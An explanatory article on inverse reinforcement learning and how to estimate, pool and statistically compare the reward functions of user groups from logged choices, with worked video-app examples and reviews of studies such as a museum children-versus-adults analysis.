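# Inferring the reward functions of user groups from their behaviour

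## What is a reward function, and how is one inferred from behaviour?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of statistical methods for inferring what a decision-maker wants from a record of what it did. The result is a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action, with higher numbers for those the analyst infers the decision-maker wants more. Computer scientists began working on the problem around the end of the 1990s, largely so that robots and driving software could learn from demonstrations when nobody knew how to write down the goal. By then, economists had spent more than a decade fitting very similar models to people's choices, as Rawat and Rust (2026) recount in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

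The same methods apply to people who use a shop, a streaming service or a chatbot. These people often want different things from the same system, so an analyst will often want a separate estimate for each user group, a set of users whom the analyst treats as sharing a reward function. Someone may have defined the groups in advance (subscribers, teenagers, new customers), or an algorithm may have found them in the logs. In both cases the underlying method is the same as for a single decision-maker, so an example with one user is enough to show how it works.

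### One user and two options

Suppose a user opens a video app every evening, is offered a documentary and a short clip, and plays one of them. The situation (called the "state" in the technical literature) is everything that bears on the choice, including the two items, the hour, and what the user watched yesterday. The action is the user's choice of video. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, such as playing the documentary with probability 0.73 whenever these two items appear together. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as a single session.

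The reward function assigns one number to playing the documentary and another to playing the clip. Analysts seldom estimate a free number for every item in a catalogue. They describe each option by a few measured attributes, or features, and let the reward be a weighted sum of them:

$$r_\theta(s,a)=\theta_1 f_1(s,a)+\theta_2 f_2(s,a)+\dots$$

Here $f_1$ might be 1 for a documentary and 0 for anything else, and $f_2$ might be the price. Each $\theta$ is the weight on a feature, so estimating the reward function means estimating the weights. The sum leaves out anything the user cares about that nobody measured.

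Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard formal frame, the Markov decision process. To the situations, actions and rewards it adds a starting distribution $I$, a table $\mathcal{T}$ of transition probabilities (how likely each next situation is, given the present situation and action), and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the further off they lie. A decision-maker with policy $\pi$ then produces a given trajectory $\tau$ with probability

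$$p(\tau)=I(s_0)\prod_{t}\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\pi(a_t\mid s_t).$$

In this product, only $\pi$ depends on what the user wants. The other factors describe how the app responds. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains software by trial and error, starts from a reward function and searches for the policy with the highest expected discounted total reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) seeks to infer the reward function from the policy, or from a sample of the trajectories it produced.

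### Whose reward function?

A video service's log records both which videos the recommender chose to show and what the user chose from those videos. An analyst who studies one of these decision-makers treats the other as part of the environment.

This makes it easy to mix up three things. The first is the users' reward function over items, which describes what the group wants and is inferred from what its members chose among the items on screen. The second is the objective the designers gave the agent, a formula in the training code that anyone with access can read. It might reward minutes watched, or clicks plus a bonus for titles that the company owns. The third is the agent's implied objective, the reward function under which its decisions would be optimal or nearly so. An analyst has to infer this from the agent's own behaviour, much as one infers users' wants from theirs. The implied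 objective may match neither of the other two. Training is imperfect and uses limited data, so an agent rewarded for minutes watched could end up ranking items almost as if only clicks counted.

Play counts can make a user seem to prefer whatever the recommender offers most often. Suppose a recommender offers a user a documentary and a clip on 10 evenings, and two clips on another 90. The user picks the documentary on 9 of the 10 evenings when it is available. The totals are 91 clips and 9 documentaries, mostly because of what the recommender offered. Only the 10 evenings with both options carry information about whether the user prefers documentaries to clips, and they strongly suggest that the user does.

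People other than users also have a stake in recommendations. *Beyond Personalization* (Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues, 2019) divides the stakeholders of a recommender into consumers, who receive the recommendations; providers, who supply the items and may gain when a consumer chooses one; and the system, meaning the platform's operator. Recommendations can also affect outsiders, such as the neighbours of a flat let to tourists through a platform. The operator's interest depends on the platform. A shop that earns a commission on each sale gains roughly when the other parties gain, whereas the operator of an educational site may want learners to follow its curriculum regardless of what they would have picked. Providers also reveal something about their preferences through their behaviour, as when an Airbnb host accepts some guests and declines others.

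Abdollahpouri and colleagues argue that we can't read a recommender's score as a prediction of the user's preference once the operator promotes some items out of fairness to their providers. In a purely user-oriented recommender, an item that the user likes at least as much as another should score at least as high. With such promotion, that ordering may not hold, because the score combines the interests of several parties. An analyst who assumes that the top-ranked item is the user's favourite therefore ignores the influence of the providers and the operator.

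### The inverse problem

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for behaviour that is optimal. The analyst receives a policy, or a finite set of trajectories, on the understanding that the decision-maker could not have done better, and must find the reward function that the behaviour maximises. They first characterised every reward function that qualifies. When there are finitely many situations and the rewards attach to situations alone, the condition is a set of linear inequalities:

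$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

$R$ lists the reward of each situation. $P_\pi$ holds the transition probabilities under the observed policy, $P_a$ holds those under action $a$, and $I$ is now the identity matrix. The expression $(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$ gives the long-run value of each situation for someone who follows the observed policy. The condition therefore requires that the observed action lead, on average, to situations at least as valuable as those reached by any other action.

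A reward function that is zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities for any behaviour, because every action is optimal for someone who wants nothing in particular. Many other reward functions also satisfy them, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that the reward stays undetermined even with perfect information about optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell proposed choosing, from the reward functions that qualify, the one that most sharply separates the observed policy from the alternatives, which a linear program can find.

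The documentary user exposes a more basic problem with this scheme. Suppose the log shows 73 documentaries in 100 choices between the same kind of documentary and the same kind of clip. An optimal user would choose the documentary every time if it were worth more than the clip, and never if it were worth less. Only exact indifference makes a 73–27 split optimal, so a method that assumes perfect behaviour has to conclude that this user does not care, which is surely the wrong reading of a nearly three-to-one preference. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) argued more generally in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that methods that look for a reward function under which the observed behaviour is clearly best run into trouble when no single reward function makes that behaviour both optimal and much better than the alternatives. This happens whenever people are imperfect or the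 model leaves out something they respond to.

For some purposes, an analyst can match the behaviour without inferring a reward function. The analyst can record "documentary, 0.73" and stop there, as imitation learning does. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng showed in 2004 why a version of this works well for training an agent. If the true reward is a weighted sum of features, and the imitator collects the same expected total of each feature as the person it copies, then the imitator earns the same reward as that person whatever the true weights are. Because this holds for any weights, the match does not reveal the true ones. Nor can the analyst tell from the figure 0.73 what the user would do on a screen they have not yet met, such as one where the documentary costs money. To predict that choice, or to judge whether a change to the app leaves the user better off, the analyst needs an estimate of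 what the user was trading against what.

Economists have their own approach, revealed preference, which Krishnamurthy (2025) connects to IRL in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*. Given a buyer's purchases at various prices, a theorem by Sydney Afriat states exactly when some utility function (the economists' term for a reward function) could have produced them, and provides a family of functions that fit. These utilities are ordinal, meaning that any transformation that preserves their order fits equally well. We therefore learn that the buyer prefers one basket to another, but not how strongly.

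### Choices with noise in them

Most IRL gets past indifference and mere ordering by letting people choose imperfectly in a specified way. The softmax choice rule makes better actions more likely, in proportion to the exponential of their value:

$$P(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a)\}}{\sum_{a'}\exp\{\beta\,Q(s,a')\}}.$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the value of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. If the choice has no later consequences, this value is just its reward. The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the user chooses. When $\beta$ is zero, the user picks at random, and as it grows, the user comes closer to picking the best option every time. Behaviour depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the rewards, so a user with strong preferences who chooses inconsistently can produce the same log as one with weak preferences who chooses consistently. $\beta$ is usually fixed at 1, so all estimated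 weights are measured relative to the noise in the user's own choices.

Now the 73 choices can yield a number. Let the clip be worth 0 and the documentary $\theta$. The rule gives the documentary a probability of $p=e^\theta/(e^\theta+1)$, and the logarithm of the probability of the whole log is

$$L(\theta)=73\,\theta-100\ln(1+e^\theta),$$

with slope $73-100p$. The slope is the number of documentaries the user played minus the number that the current weight predicts. A weight of 0 predicts 50, which is 23 too few, so the weight should rise. Raising it by a fiftieth of the shortfall gives 0.46, which predicts about 61; the next step gives 0.69 and a prediction of about 67, and the one after that 0.82 and 69. The steps shrink as the gap closes, and the weight comes to rest where the prediction is exactly 73, at $\theta=\ln(0.73/0.27)$, or about 1.0.

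With several features, the slope has one component per feature, equal to the observed total minus the predicted total. Examples are the number of documentaries played minus the number predicted, and the money spent minus the amount predicted. If users collect more of a feature than the model predicts, fitting raises its weight.

The strength of preference comes from the softmax rule, which converts the frequencies in the log into amounts of reward. The rule assumes that people err less often when more reward is at stake, according to a particular formula. It also determines how the estimate carries over to new screens, because the ratio between the chances of choosing two options never depends on what else is on offer. If a screen shows two documentaries and one clip, the rule predicts that users will choose a documentary 84 per cent of the time, even if the second documentary is almost a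 copy of the first. Few people would expect adding a near-copy to draw that many users away from the clip.

Ziebart and colleagues reached the formula from a different starting point. They asked for a probability distribution over behaviours that reproduces the observed feature counts and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible, which means the one with the highest entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. With two options and one count there is nothing left over to be noncommittal about. Add a second clip, however, and keep the documentary feature as the only one. Seventy-three per cent for documentaries leaves open how the remaining 27 divides between the clips, and maximum entropy splits it evenly, because no feature gives a reason to do otherwise. For whole trajectories in a world without chance, the result is

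$$P(\tau\mid\theta)=\frac{\exp\{\theta^\top f_\tau\}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\tau$ is the total of each feature along the trajectory and $Z(\theta)$ makes the probabilities add to one. Trajectories with equal reward are equally likely, and better ones are exponentially likelier. Fitting the weights by maximum likelihood gives the same answer as maximising entropy under the matching constraint, so the slope is again observed counts minus predicted counts. This settles the tie that feature matching left open, though by a principle about distributions. No new fact about the user has come in.

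### When a choice changes what comes next

So far tonight's pick has had no effect on tomorrow's screen. Recommenders respond to what people play, and a user who has noticed this may choose partly for the sake of what will follow. The value of an action then includes the value of where it leads:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\mathcal{T}(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\ln\sum_{a}\exp Q(s,a).$$

This pair of equations is the soft Bellman equation. $V(s)$ is the value of being in situation $s$ before choosing an action. Each value depends on later ones, so a computer has to solve the equations together, usually by working backwards or by repeated updating.

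Give the documentary user a session of two screens. The first offers a documentary and a clip. After a documentary the second screen offers the same pair again; after a clip it offers two clips. The second screen is worth $\ln(e^\theta+1)$ in the one case and $\ln 2$ in the other, so on the first screen the documentary is ahead by

$$\theta+\gamma\,[\ln(e^\theta+1)-\ln 2].$$

Suppose that users again take the documentary on 73 first screens out of 100, which puts the total lead at about 1.0. If they ignore the future ($\gamma=0$), the whole lead reflects their liking for the documentary itself, and the weight is 1.0 as before. With $\gamma=0.5$ the weight is 0.77, and with $\gamma=1$ it is 0.63, because part of the lead now comes from the better screen that follows the documentary. The same first-screen data therefore yield three different weights, depending on how far ahead the analyst assumes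 users look. The second screen gives some help in telling these cases apart. Nothing follows it, so users who weigh the future fully should choose the documentary there about 65 per cent of the time, against 73 per cent for users who never look ahead. Real logs rarely include such a clear final choice, and Rawat and Rust report that researchers often treat the discount factor as known in advance.

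The estimation procedure extends the one-screen case. A backward pass uses the current weights to calculate the values, which determine the policy. A forward pass then calculates how often that policy would visit each situation, and so how much of each feature it would collect. Each weight changes by a small multiple of the observed feature count minus the predicted count, and the cycle repeats until the counts agree. Every cycle requires solving a full planning problem, which is the main reason IRL takes so much computation.

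Gleave and Toyer explain that the entropy of whole trajectories includes randomness in the world as well as in the user's choices, and that maximising it makes the model assume users favour risk. For example, a user might choose between a "surprise me" button, which leads to an item worth 2 or an item worth 0 with equal chances, and an item worth 1 for certain. Both options are worth 1 on average. Yet the 2008 method, in the approximation it uses for random outcomes, weights the button by the average of $e^2$ and $e^0$, about 4.2, and the certain item by $e^1$, about 2.7, so it predicts that users press the button 61 per cent of the time. Brian Ziebart and co-workers later replaced trajectory entropy with *causal* entropy, which counts only the randomness in the user's choices given what the user knows at each moment. The causal version predicts an even split in this example, and the two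 versions are the same where outcomes are certain.

In the 2008 paper, Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on satellite-positioning data from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of hard left turns. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and end points. The most likely route under the fitted weights shared 79 per cent of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72 per cent for a rule that picks the fastest route and just under 78 per cent for the best rival method. The improvements were statistically significant, but the fastest-route rule achieved much of this accuracy without using anything learned about drivers' preferences. The test also measures only how well the weights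 predict routes, so it cannot confirm that drivers dislike hard left turns as much as the weights imply. The weights are a single set fitted to all 25 drivers together, which Ziebart and colleagues called the drivers' "collective utility function".

Later work has mostly tried to scale these methods up, using neural networks instead of hand-picked features and learning from recorded transitions instead of a written-out table $\mathcal{T}$. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips, and improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

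### A distribution instead of a single answer

Maximum likelihood returns a single weight, but 100 choices do not determine the weight exactly. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, instead returns a probability distribution over reward functions. The analyst chooses a prior, a distribution expressing what seemed plausible before seeing the data, multiplies it by the softmax likelihood of the observed choices, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1. Except in the simplest problems, no formula gives the resulting distribution, so a program draws a large sample of reward functions from it, with more probable ones drawn more often.

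For the documentary user, suppose the prior is a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. After 73 documentaries in 100 choices, the distribution peaks near 0.95 with a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a weight of zero is hardly credible. After only 7 documentaries in 10 choices, it would peak near 0.58 with a standard deviation of 0.55, and indifference would remain quite possible. The maximum-likelihood estimate would be 0.85, which on its own looks almost as decisive as the estimate from 100 choices. The distribution is therefore especially useful for small user groups, because it shows how uncertain the estimate is. It also keeps every reward function that fits the data and that the prior allows, whereas other methods choose one by rule. Such rules can amount to hidden priors. Rawat and Rust cite Ramachandran and Amir's finding that Ng and Russell's tie-break is equivalent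 to a Bayesian estimate under a prior that favours rewards with few non-zero entries.

The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments. The original version also scores each action by the value of acting perfectly from then on, so it allows for error only at the present step. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes between two points, where two of the routes share their first stretch. The driver first chooses between two equally good turnings, so the separate route gets a probability of 50 per cent and the other two get 25 per cent each. Their own model gives each route a probability of one third. The routes can branch differently on the return trip, and the action-by-action model then assigns different probabilities to the same roads.

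### The economists' version

In 1987 John Rust extended Daniel McFadden's models of one-off choice to sequences of choices, founding what economists call dynamic discrete choice. It assumes that the person is fully rational and always takes the best action, but that each option carries a momentary bonus or penalty (a shock) that the person sees and the analyst does not. For example, the user may be tired tonight, or a friend may have just mentioned the clip. If the shocks are independent draws from the type 1 extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the choice probabilities that the analyst should expect follow the softmax rule exactly, and the values obey the soft Bellman equation. Rawat and Rust show that this model and maximum causal entropy IRL are nearly the same mathematically, with the spread $\sigma$ of the shocks corresponding to $1/\beta$. They also point out that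 economists attribute the randomness to circumstances the analyst cannot see, while maximum-entropy IRL builds a preference for randomising into the objective.

Choice frequencies cannot show which of these readings is correct, and the fitted weight is the same under both, but the readings have opposite implications for what a service should show. If the 27 evenings with a clip were mistakes, as in Bayesian IRL, then showing only the documentary helps the user by raising average reward from 0.73 to 1.0. If the user had a good but unrecorded reason on each of those evenings, removing the clip harms the user by lowering average reward, shocks included, from $\ln(e^{1.0}+1)$, about 1.3, to 1.0.

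IRL researchers mostly use the estimated reward to build an agent that behaves well, whereas economists use it to predict what people will do after an unprecedented change and whether it will leave them better off. The economists' aim suits questions about users. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Peter Lee, K. Sudhir and Tong Wang of people who read fiction in instalments, each of whom weighs the price of the next episode against the expected pleasure of the rest of the story. Lee and co-authors fixed the value of giving up the story at zero, estimated the reward of reading on from the text of the chapters, and used the result to simulate other prices. In the simulations, charging for the most gripping episodes and leaving weaker ones free kept readers going and brought in more money. That forecast depends on setting the value of giving up at zero and on readers having roughly accurate expectations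 of what comes next, which methods that learn from recorded transitions assume without stating it.

Standard dynamic discrete choice models also assume that the shocks are independent from one choice to the next, so a reason for preferring the clip tonight has no bearing on tomorrow's choice. This assumption matters a great deal when the log covers more than one person, because lasting differences in taste between people violate it. Suppose half of the 100 choices came from people who take the documentary 95 per cent of the time, and half from people who take it 51 per cent of the time. The documentary is still chosen 73 times and the pooled weight is still 1.0, but the weights of the two halves are 2.9 and 0.04.

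## How are the rewards of known user groups estimated and compared?

Suppose the video service knows which users belong to group A and which to group B because they gave their age when they signed up. On 100 screens that offer one documentary and one clip, members of A play the documentary 73 times. On another 100 such screens, members of B play it 27 times. A pooled estimate uses one reward function for both groups. Because users chose the documentary in 100 of the 200 choices, the estimated weight is 0, which would mean that users don't care which video plays. This describes neither group. Fitting each group separately gives +1.0 for A and −1.0 for B.

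The pooled weight also depends on who used the service. If A had made 80 per cent of the choices, documentaries would have had a 64 per cent share and the pooled weight would have been 0.57, although nobody's taste had changed. Heavy users also affect the pooled weight more than light users, because they make more choices.

The pooled weight also usually differs from the average of the groups' weights. The two halves of the log at the end of the last section had weights of 2.9 and 0.04, which average 1.5, but the pooled weight was 1.0. This is because the softmax curve flattens as choices approach certainty. If a group's share of documentary choices rises from 95 to 99 per cent, its weight rises from 2.9 to 4.6, but the pooled count of documentaries barely changes.

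### Separate, shared and hierarchical fits

The simplest remedy is to fit each group $g$ on its own log:

$$\hat\theta_g=\arg\max_{\theta}L_g(\theta),\qquad L_g(\theta)=\sum_{(s,a)\,\in\,\text{log of }g}\ln P_\theta(a\mid s),$$

where $P_\theta$ is the softmax rule with weights $\theta$. Nothing that A does then affects the estimate for B. Separate fits suit large groups that the analyst has no reason to think alike. In small groups they behave badly. Seven documentaries in ten choices give a weight of 0.85 with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of about 0.7. If all ten choices were documentaries, the likelihood would keep rising with the weight, and the estimate would be infinite.

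If the app responds differently to each group, sessions with several screens need a separate table of transition probabilities for each group. In the earlier two-screen example, 73 documentaries on 100 first screens gave a weight of 0.77 at $\gamma=0.5$, because choosing the documentary also led to a better second screen. If the app showed group B the same second screen whatever its members chose, the same 73 choices would imply a weight of 1.0. An analyst who used one table for both groups would miss this difference in taste.

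A second approach gives all groups a common set of weights and lets each group depart from it:

$$\theta_g=\theta_0+\delta_g,\qquad \max_{\theta_0,\,\delta}\;\sum_g L_g(\theta_0+\delta_g)-\lambda\sum_g\lVert\delta_g\rVert^2 .$$

The penalty $\lambda$ controls how strongly the fit limits the departures $\delta_g$. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the fit approaches the separate fits, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the pooled fit. The analyst can also allow departures on only some features, for example by using one price weight for everybody and separate topic weights for each group. That helps when prices vary too little within a small group to estimate its own price weight. This structure would be natural for the drivers in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which made a separate maximum-entropy fit for each driver.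 The fits showed that most of them cared about keeping down the risk in front and behind, while their weights on speed, comfort and interaction with other cars varied.

The division of weights into shared and group-specific parts is partly a convention. If group A's weight is 1.0 and group B's is 0.4, a shared weight of 0.7 with departures of +0.3 and −0.3 fits exactly as well as a shared weight of 0.4 with departures of +0.6 and 0. The penalty favours the first version because its squared departures have a smaller sum. The difference between the groups is 0.6 in both versions, so it is a better number to report than the departures.

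A hierarchical model treats the groups' weights as draws from one distribution, and estimates the centre $\mu$ and spread $\tau$ of that distribution along with the weights themselves. With a bell curve for the distribution, each group's estimate is approximately

$$\tilde\theta_g=\mu+\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v_g}\,(\hat\theta_g-\mu),$$

where $v_g$ is the squared standard error of the group's separate estimate. Suppose that the groups' weights centre on 0.3 with a spread of 0.5. The group with seven documentaries in ten choices then moves from 0.85 to 0.49, while a group with 73 in 100 moves only from 0.99 to 0.88. The calculation is the Bayesian one from the last section, except that the prior now comes from the other groups.

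Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, built a hierarchical model in which each demonstrator has a reward function drawn from a common, initially unknown distribution. They tested it on simulated decision problems, with one 50-step demonstration per reward function, and compared it with their earlier method, which assumed that all demonstrations shared a single reward function. Policies computed from the hierarchical estimates lost less reward, and their advantage grew as demonstrations were added, while the single-reward method slowly got worse. The test favoured the hierarchical model because the simulated rewards were drawn from the same sort of hierarchy that it assumes.

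Hierarchical fits are most useful when there are many groups and some are small. Two groups alone provide almost no information about $\tau$. But the fewer choices a group has made, the more strongly the formula pulls its estimate towards the common mean, so a small group with unusual tastes will look more ordinary than it is. The estimates improve on average across groups, but they can get worse for the group an analyst set out to study.

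### Testing a difference

The softmax rule is the multinomial logit model of econometrics, as Rawat and Rust explain, so the usual statistical tests for that model apply to groups. For the 200 choices of A and B, the log-likelihood is −138.6 under the pooled weight and −116.7 under separate weights. Twice the difference is 44. If the groups had the same taste, this figure would exceed 3.8 only about one time in twenty, so their tastes almost certainly differ. With ten choices per group, split 7–3 and 3–7, the estimated weights are +0.85 and −0.85, nearly as far apart as before, but the figure is 3.3. This is below 3.8, so the data are compatible with no difference in taste.

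This test counts every choice as independent evidence. If five people made group A's 100 choices, the effective sample is much closer to five than to 100, because a single user who likes documentaries can account for twenty of the choices. The bootstrap addresses this by resampling users. The analyst draws users at random from group A, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original group, and keeps each drawn user's whole history. Resampling single choices would break up these histories and so would not solve the problem. After doing the same for group B, the analyst refits both sets of weights and records the difference between them. The analyst repeats this a thousand times, and the middle 95 per cent of the differences form an approximate confidence interval. With only five users in a group, even this interval is unreliable.

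The analyst can also test whether separate models predict the choices of new users better than a pooled model does. The analyst fits both to four fifths of the users, then computes the probability that each gives to the choices of the remaining fifth. Extra weights always improve the fit to the data used for fitting, but they improve predictions for new users only if the groups differ in a stable way. For A and B, separate weights should raise the average log-probability of a new choice from −0.69 to about −0.58, or 12 per cent more probability per choice. In a log of several million sessions, nearly any difference will pass a significance test, so the analyst can use the gain in prediction to judge whether the difference is large enough to matter.

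Reward functions built from neural networks are harder to test. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) point out that flexible IRL methods generally lack valid confidence intervals. Economists' classical methods provide intervals only for reward formulas with a fixed set of parameters, and these intervals can be invalid if the formula is wrong. A network that smooths its estimates to avoid overfitting introduces a systematic error, and refitting it on resampled users repeats that error. Van der Laan and colleagues derive a correction that restores valid intervals for several quantities computed from the reward, if the machine-learned estimates of behaviour and transitions are accurate enough.

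A significant difference between groups may reflect how consistently they choose rather than what they want. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) develops a test for differences between human raters under a model in which they share one set of reward weights but differ in "rationality", which corresponds to choice consistency. Under that model, groups that split 73–27 and 60–40 differ only in how consistently they choose. The section on what behaviour cannot settle covers whether two groups' weights share a unit.

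### Children and adults in a museum

*Towards Learning Reward Functions from User Interactions* (Li, de Rijke and two co-authors, 2017), from the University of Amsterdam, was an early attempt to compare known groups with IRL. It used five months of logs from an archaeological museum, where visitors could enter their age and preferences and then use information points on eight topics, each with three objects. From about 21,000 sessions, the researchers removed those without any interaction or without details such as age. This left 4,694 sessions, 1,135 by children and 3,559 by adults.

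They described a visitor's situation by the topic, the position of the object within the topic (first, second or third) and the time spent on it, in three bands. This makes 72 situations and 14 features. The visitor's action was the choice of the next topic. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting and ran maximum-entropy IRL separately for children and adults. The left half of the table below gives the weights they report for the topics. The right half gives the same weights minus each group's average over the eight topics.

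| Topic | Adults | Children | Adults, minus their average | Children, minus their average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.36 | 1.50 | +0.84 | +0.62 |
| Religion | 1.05 | 1.22 | +0.53 | +0.34 |
| Entertainment | 0.91 | 1.24 | +0.39 | +0.36 |
| Army | 0.68 | 0.46 | +0.16 | −0.42 |
| Trade | 0.42 | 0.77 | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Appearance | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.18 | +0.06 |
| Death | 0.13 | 0.65 | −0.39 | −0.23 |
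| Architecture | −0.71 | 0.27 | −1.23 | −0.62 |

Li and de Rijke conclude that the two groups have different reward functions. Architecture lowers the reward for adults, and they attribute children's higher weight on death to curiosity about scary things. The weights for object position are nearly equal for adults (0.62, 0.66 and 0.62), while children's weights favour the first object (0.94, 0.71 and 0.74). Li and de Rijke interpret this as adults looking at all three objects and most children stopping early.

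Some of these contrasts depend on an arbitrary choice of level. Every situation in the model has exactly one topic, so adding the same amount to all eight topic weights raises every situation's reward equally and changes no predicted choice. Leaving the museum was not one of the actions, so the model has no outside option that could fix the level. Adults' negative weight on architecture therefore does not mean that they disliked it in any absolute sense, and children's higher weights on seven of the eight topics do not mean that they enjoyed the museum more. Subtracting each group's average weight shrinks the gap between the groups on death from 0.51 to 0.15 and removes the gap on trade. Even these results depend on the reference point, because the groups do differ on trade when it is measured against food, where it is 0.94 lower for adults and 0.73 lower for children. Only differences between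 two topics' weights can be compared across groups. For example, adults' weight on army is 0.26 above their weight on trade, while children's is 0.31 below.

The published weights have no standard errors or intervals, so we can't tell whether those gaps would appear again in a second batch of visitors. The army–trade reversal might be a real difference, or it might be about as large as the difference between two random halves of the adults. It is also unclear whether children really put entertainment (1.24) above religion (1.22). The children had fewer than a third as many sessions as the adults, so their estimates should be roughly 1.8 times as noisy, which alone would make them look different. Eight comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, if they were independent, would also produce at least one false difference about a third of the time.

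Further analysis of the logs could have settled much of this. Shuffling the ages among the sessions and refitting a thousand times would have shown how large a gap chance produces. The study also did not test whether separate weights predict new sessions better than pooled ones. Since more than three quarters of the sessions dropped out, the weights at best describe visitors who used the displays and gave their details. The study is adequate evidence that IRL can run on logs of this kind, but weak evidence about children and adults. Food has the highest weight and architecture the lowest in both groups, so the table could just as easily be read as showing similar tastes.

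### A common aim and individual styles

In the museum there was no obvious task that every visitor was trying to complete. Elsewhere there is one, and groups differ mainly in how they go about it. Shoppers all want the item to arrive, for example, but some hunt for discounts and others buy the first thing that fits. Chen, Paleja and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Goal and Strategy Inference across Heterogeneous Demonstrators via Reward Network Distillation*, apply the shared-plus-specific idea to this case, with a neural network in place of each set of weights:

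$$R_i(s,a)=R_0(s,a)+\alpha_i\,S_i(s,a).$$

$R_0$ is the shared task reward, $S_i$ is the reward specific to strategy $i$, and $\alpha_i$ is the strategy's weight. The analyst must supply the strategy labels. Training alternates between two steps. In the first, a policy for each strategy generates trajectories, and the reward networks are trained to score the human trajectories above the generated ones. In the second, each policy is trained to earn more of the revised reward, which makes its trajectories harder to tell from the human ones. A penalty on the size of $S_i$ pushes what the strategies have in common into $R_0$. Chen and colleagues justify this by assuming that demonstrators prioritize completing the task over following a style.

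The first tests of the method used simulated robots, for which the true rewards were known. In one task, a cart balanced a pole using 20 strategies, such as leaning the pole left or right. In the other, a one-legged robot moved forward by hopping or crawling. The estimated task reward had a correlation of 0.998 with the true one for the pole and 0.94 for the robot. Ordinary adversarial IRL, which uses the same training scheme without dividing the reward into task and style, reached 0.51 and 0.89 because it mixed the style of some strategies into the task reward.

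The comparison with separate fits was closer. For the 20 pole strategies, the average correlation with the true strategy reward was 0.78, against 0.64 when ordinary adversarial IRL learned each strategy separately. The difference was significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test (p = 0.043) but would not have been in a two-sided test. Chen and colleagues also created the simulated demonstrators by adding a diversity bonus to the task reward, which is the additive form their method assumes, and real users may not combine aim and style in this way.

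In the test with people, ten graduate students guided a robot arm by hand to return table-tennis balls with three strokes (push, slice and topspin), forehand and backhand. After 30 minutes of training on each stroke, the robot struck 83 per cent of the balls, and with topspin, its best stroke, it returned 90 per cent. Since there was no true reward to compare with, the researchers altered the recordings so that the ball appeared to miss, and the average task reward fell from 1.48 to 1.28. This supports the claim that $R_0$ captured something about returning the ball. The strategy rewards are harder to interpret as preferences because the experimenters told the students which stroke to play.

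### Private preferences under common limits

Groups can also share restrictions. No driver may go through a wall, whatever their taste in scenery, and no viewer can play a film that the service has not licensed in their country. An analyst who ignores such a limit may conclude that everybody dislikes the missing option. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, estimate a separate set of preference weights $w_g$ for each group, together with one set $C$ of forbidden situations for all of them:

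$$P(\tau\mid C,w_g)=\frac{\exp\{w_g^\top f_\tau\}}{Z(C,w_g)}\ \text{ if }\tau\text{ avoids }C,\ \text{ and }0\text{ otherwise.}$$

The program considers forbidding only situations that no one visited, and forbids one if doing so makes the observed trajectories sufficiently more likely. Suppose that eight routes are equally rewarding and that 40 people use only four of them. Forbidding the four unused routes raises the probability of each person's route from one eighth to one quarter, which multiplies the likelihood of all 40 choices by 2^40. If only three people had been observed, the unused routes would be very weak evidence that those routes were forbidden.

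The experiments used small simulated grids. In the main one, ten trajectories came from a simulated walker who likes grass and ten from one who likes rocks, and neither could enter water. The trajectories were unlabelled, so the program also had to sort them by walker (see the next section). It recovered the water tiles and each walker's main preference, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary tiles as forbidden because neither walker had stepped on them. In a user log, the same error would mark a category as forbidden when nobody had discovered it yet.

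Shah and colleagues also ran the program with a single set of preferences for both walkers, in effect pooling them. Over 50 runs, the average log-likelihood per trajectory was −203.73 with one set and −203.70 with two. They report the gain as statistically significant, but it raises the probability per trajectory by only about 3 per cent, and a second set of weights should improve the fit to the data used for fitting anyway. The score for finding forbidden tiles (maximum 1) was 0.89 with one set and 0.91 with two, a difference well within the variation between runs. In this setting, pooling did little damage to the estimate of the common limits, so an analyst who wants only those limits may not need to separate the groups.

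### When averaging is the right choice

Pooling data across groups can give more accurate estimates when the groups are similar and data are scarce. Suppose two groups have true weights of 0.9 and 1.1, and each provides ten choices. A separate estimate for each group will typically be off by about 0.7. A pooled estimate leaves out the real difference of 0.2 between the groups, but it uses twice the data and is typically off by about 0.5, so it is more accurate for both groups.

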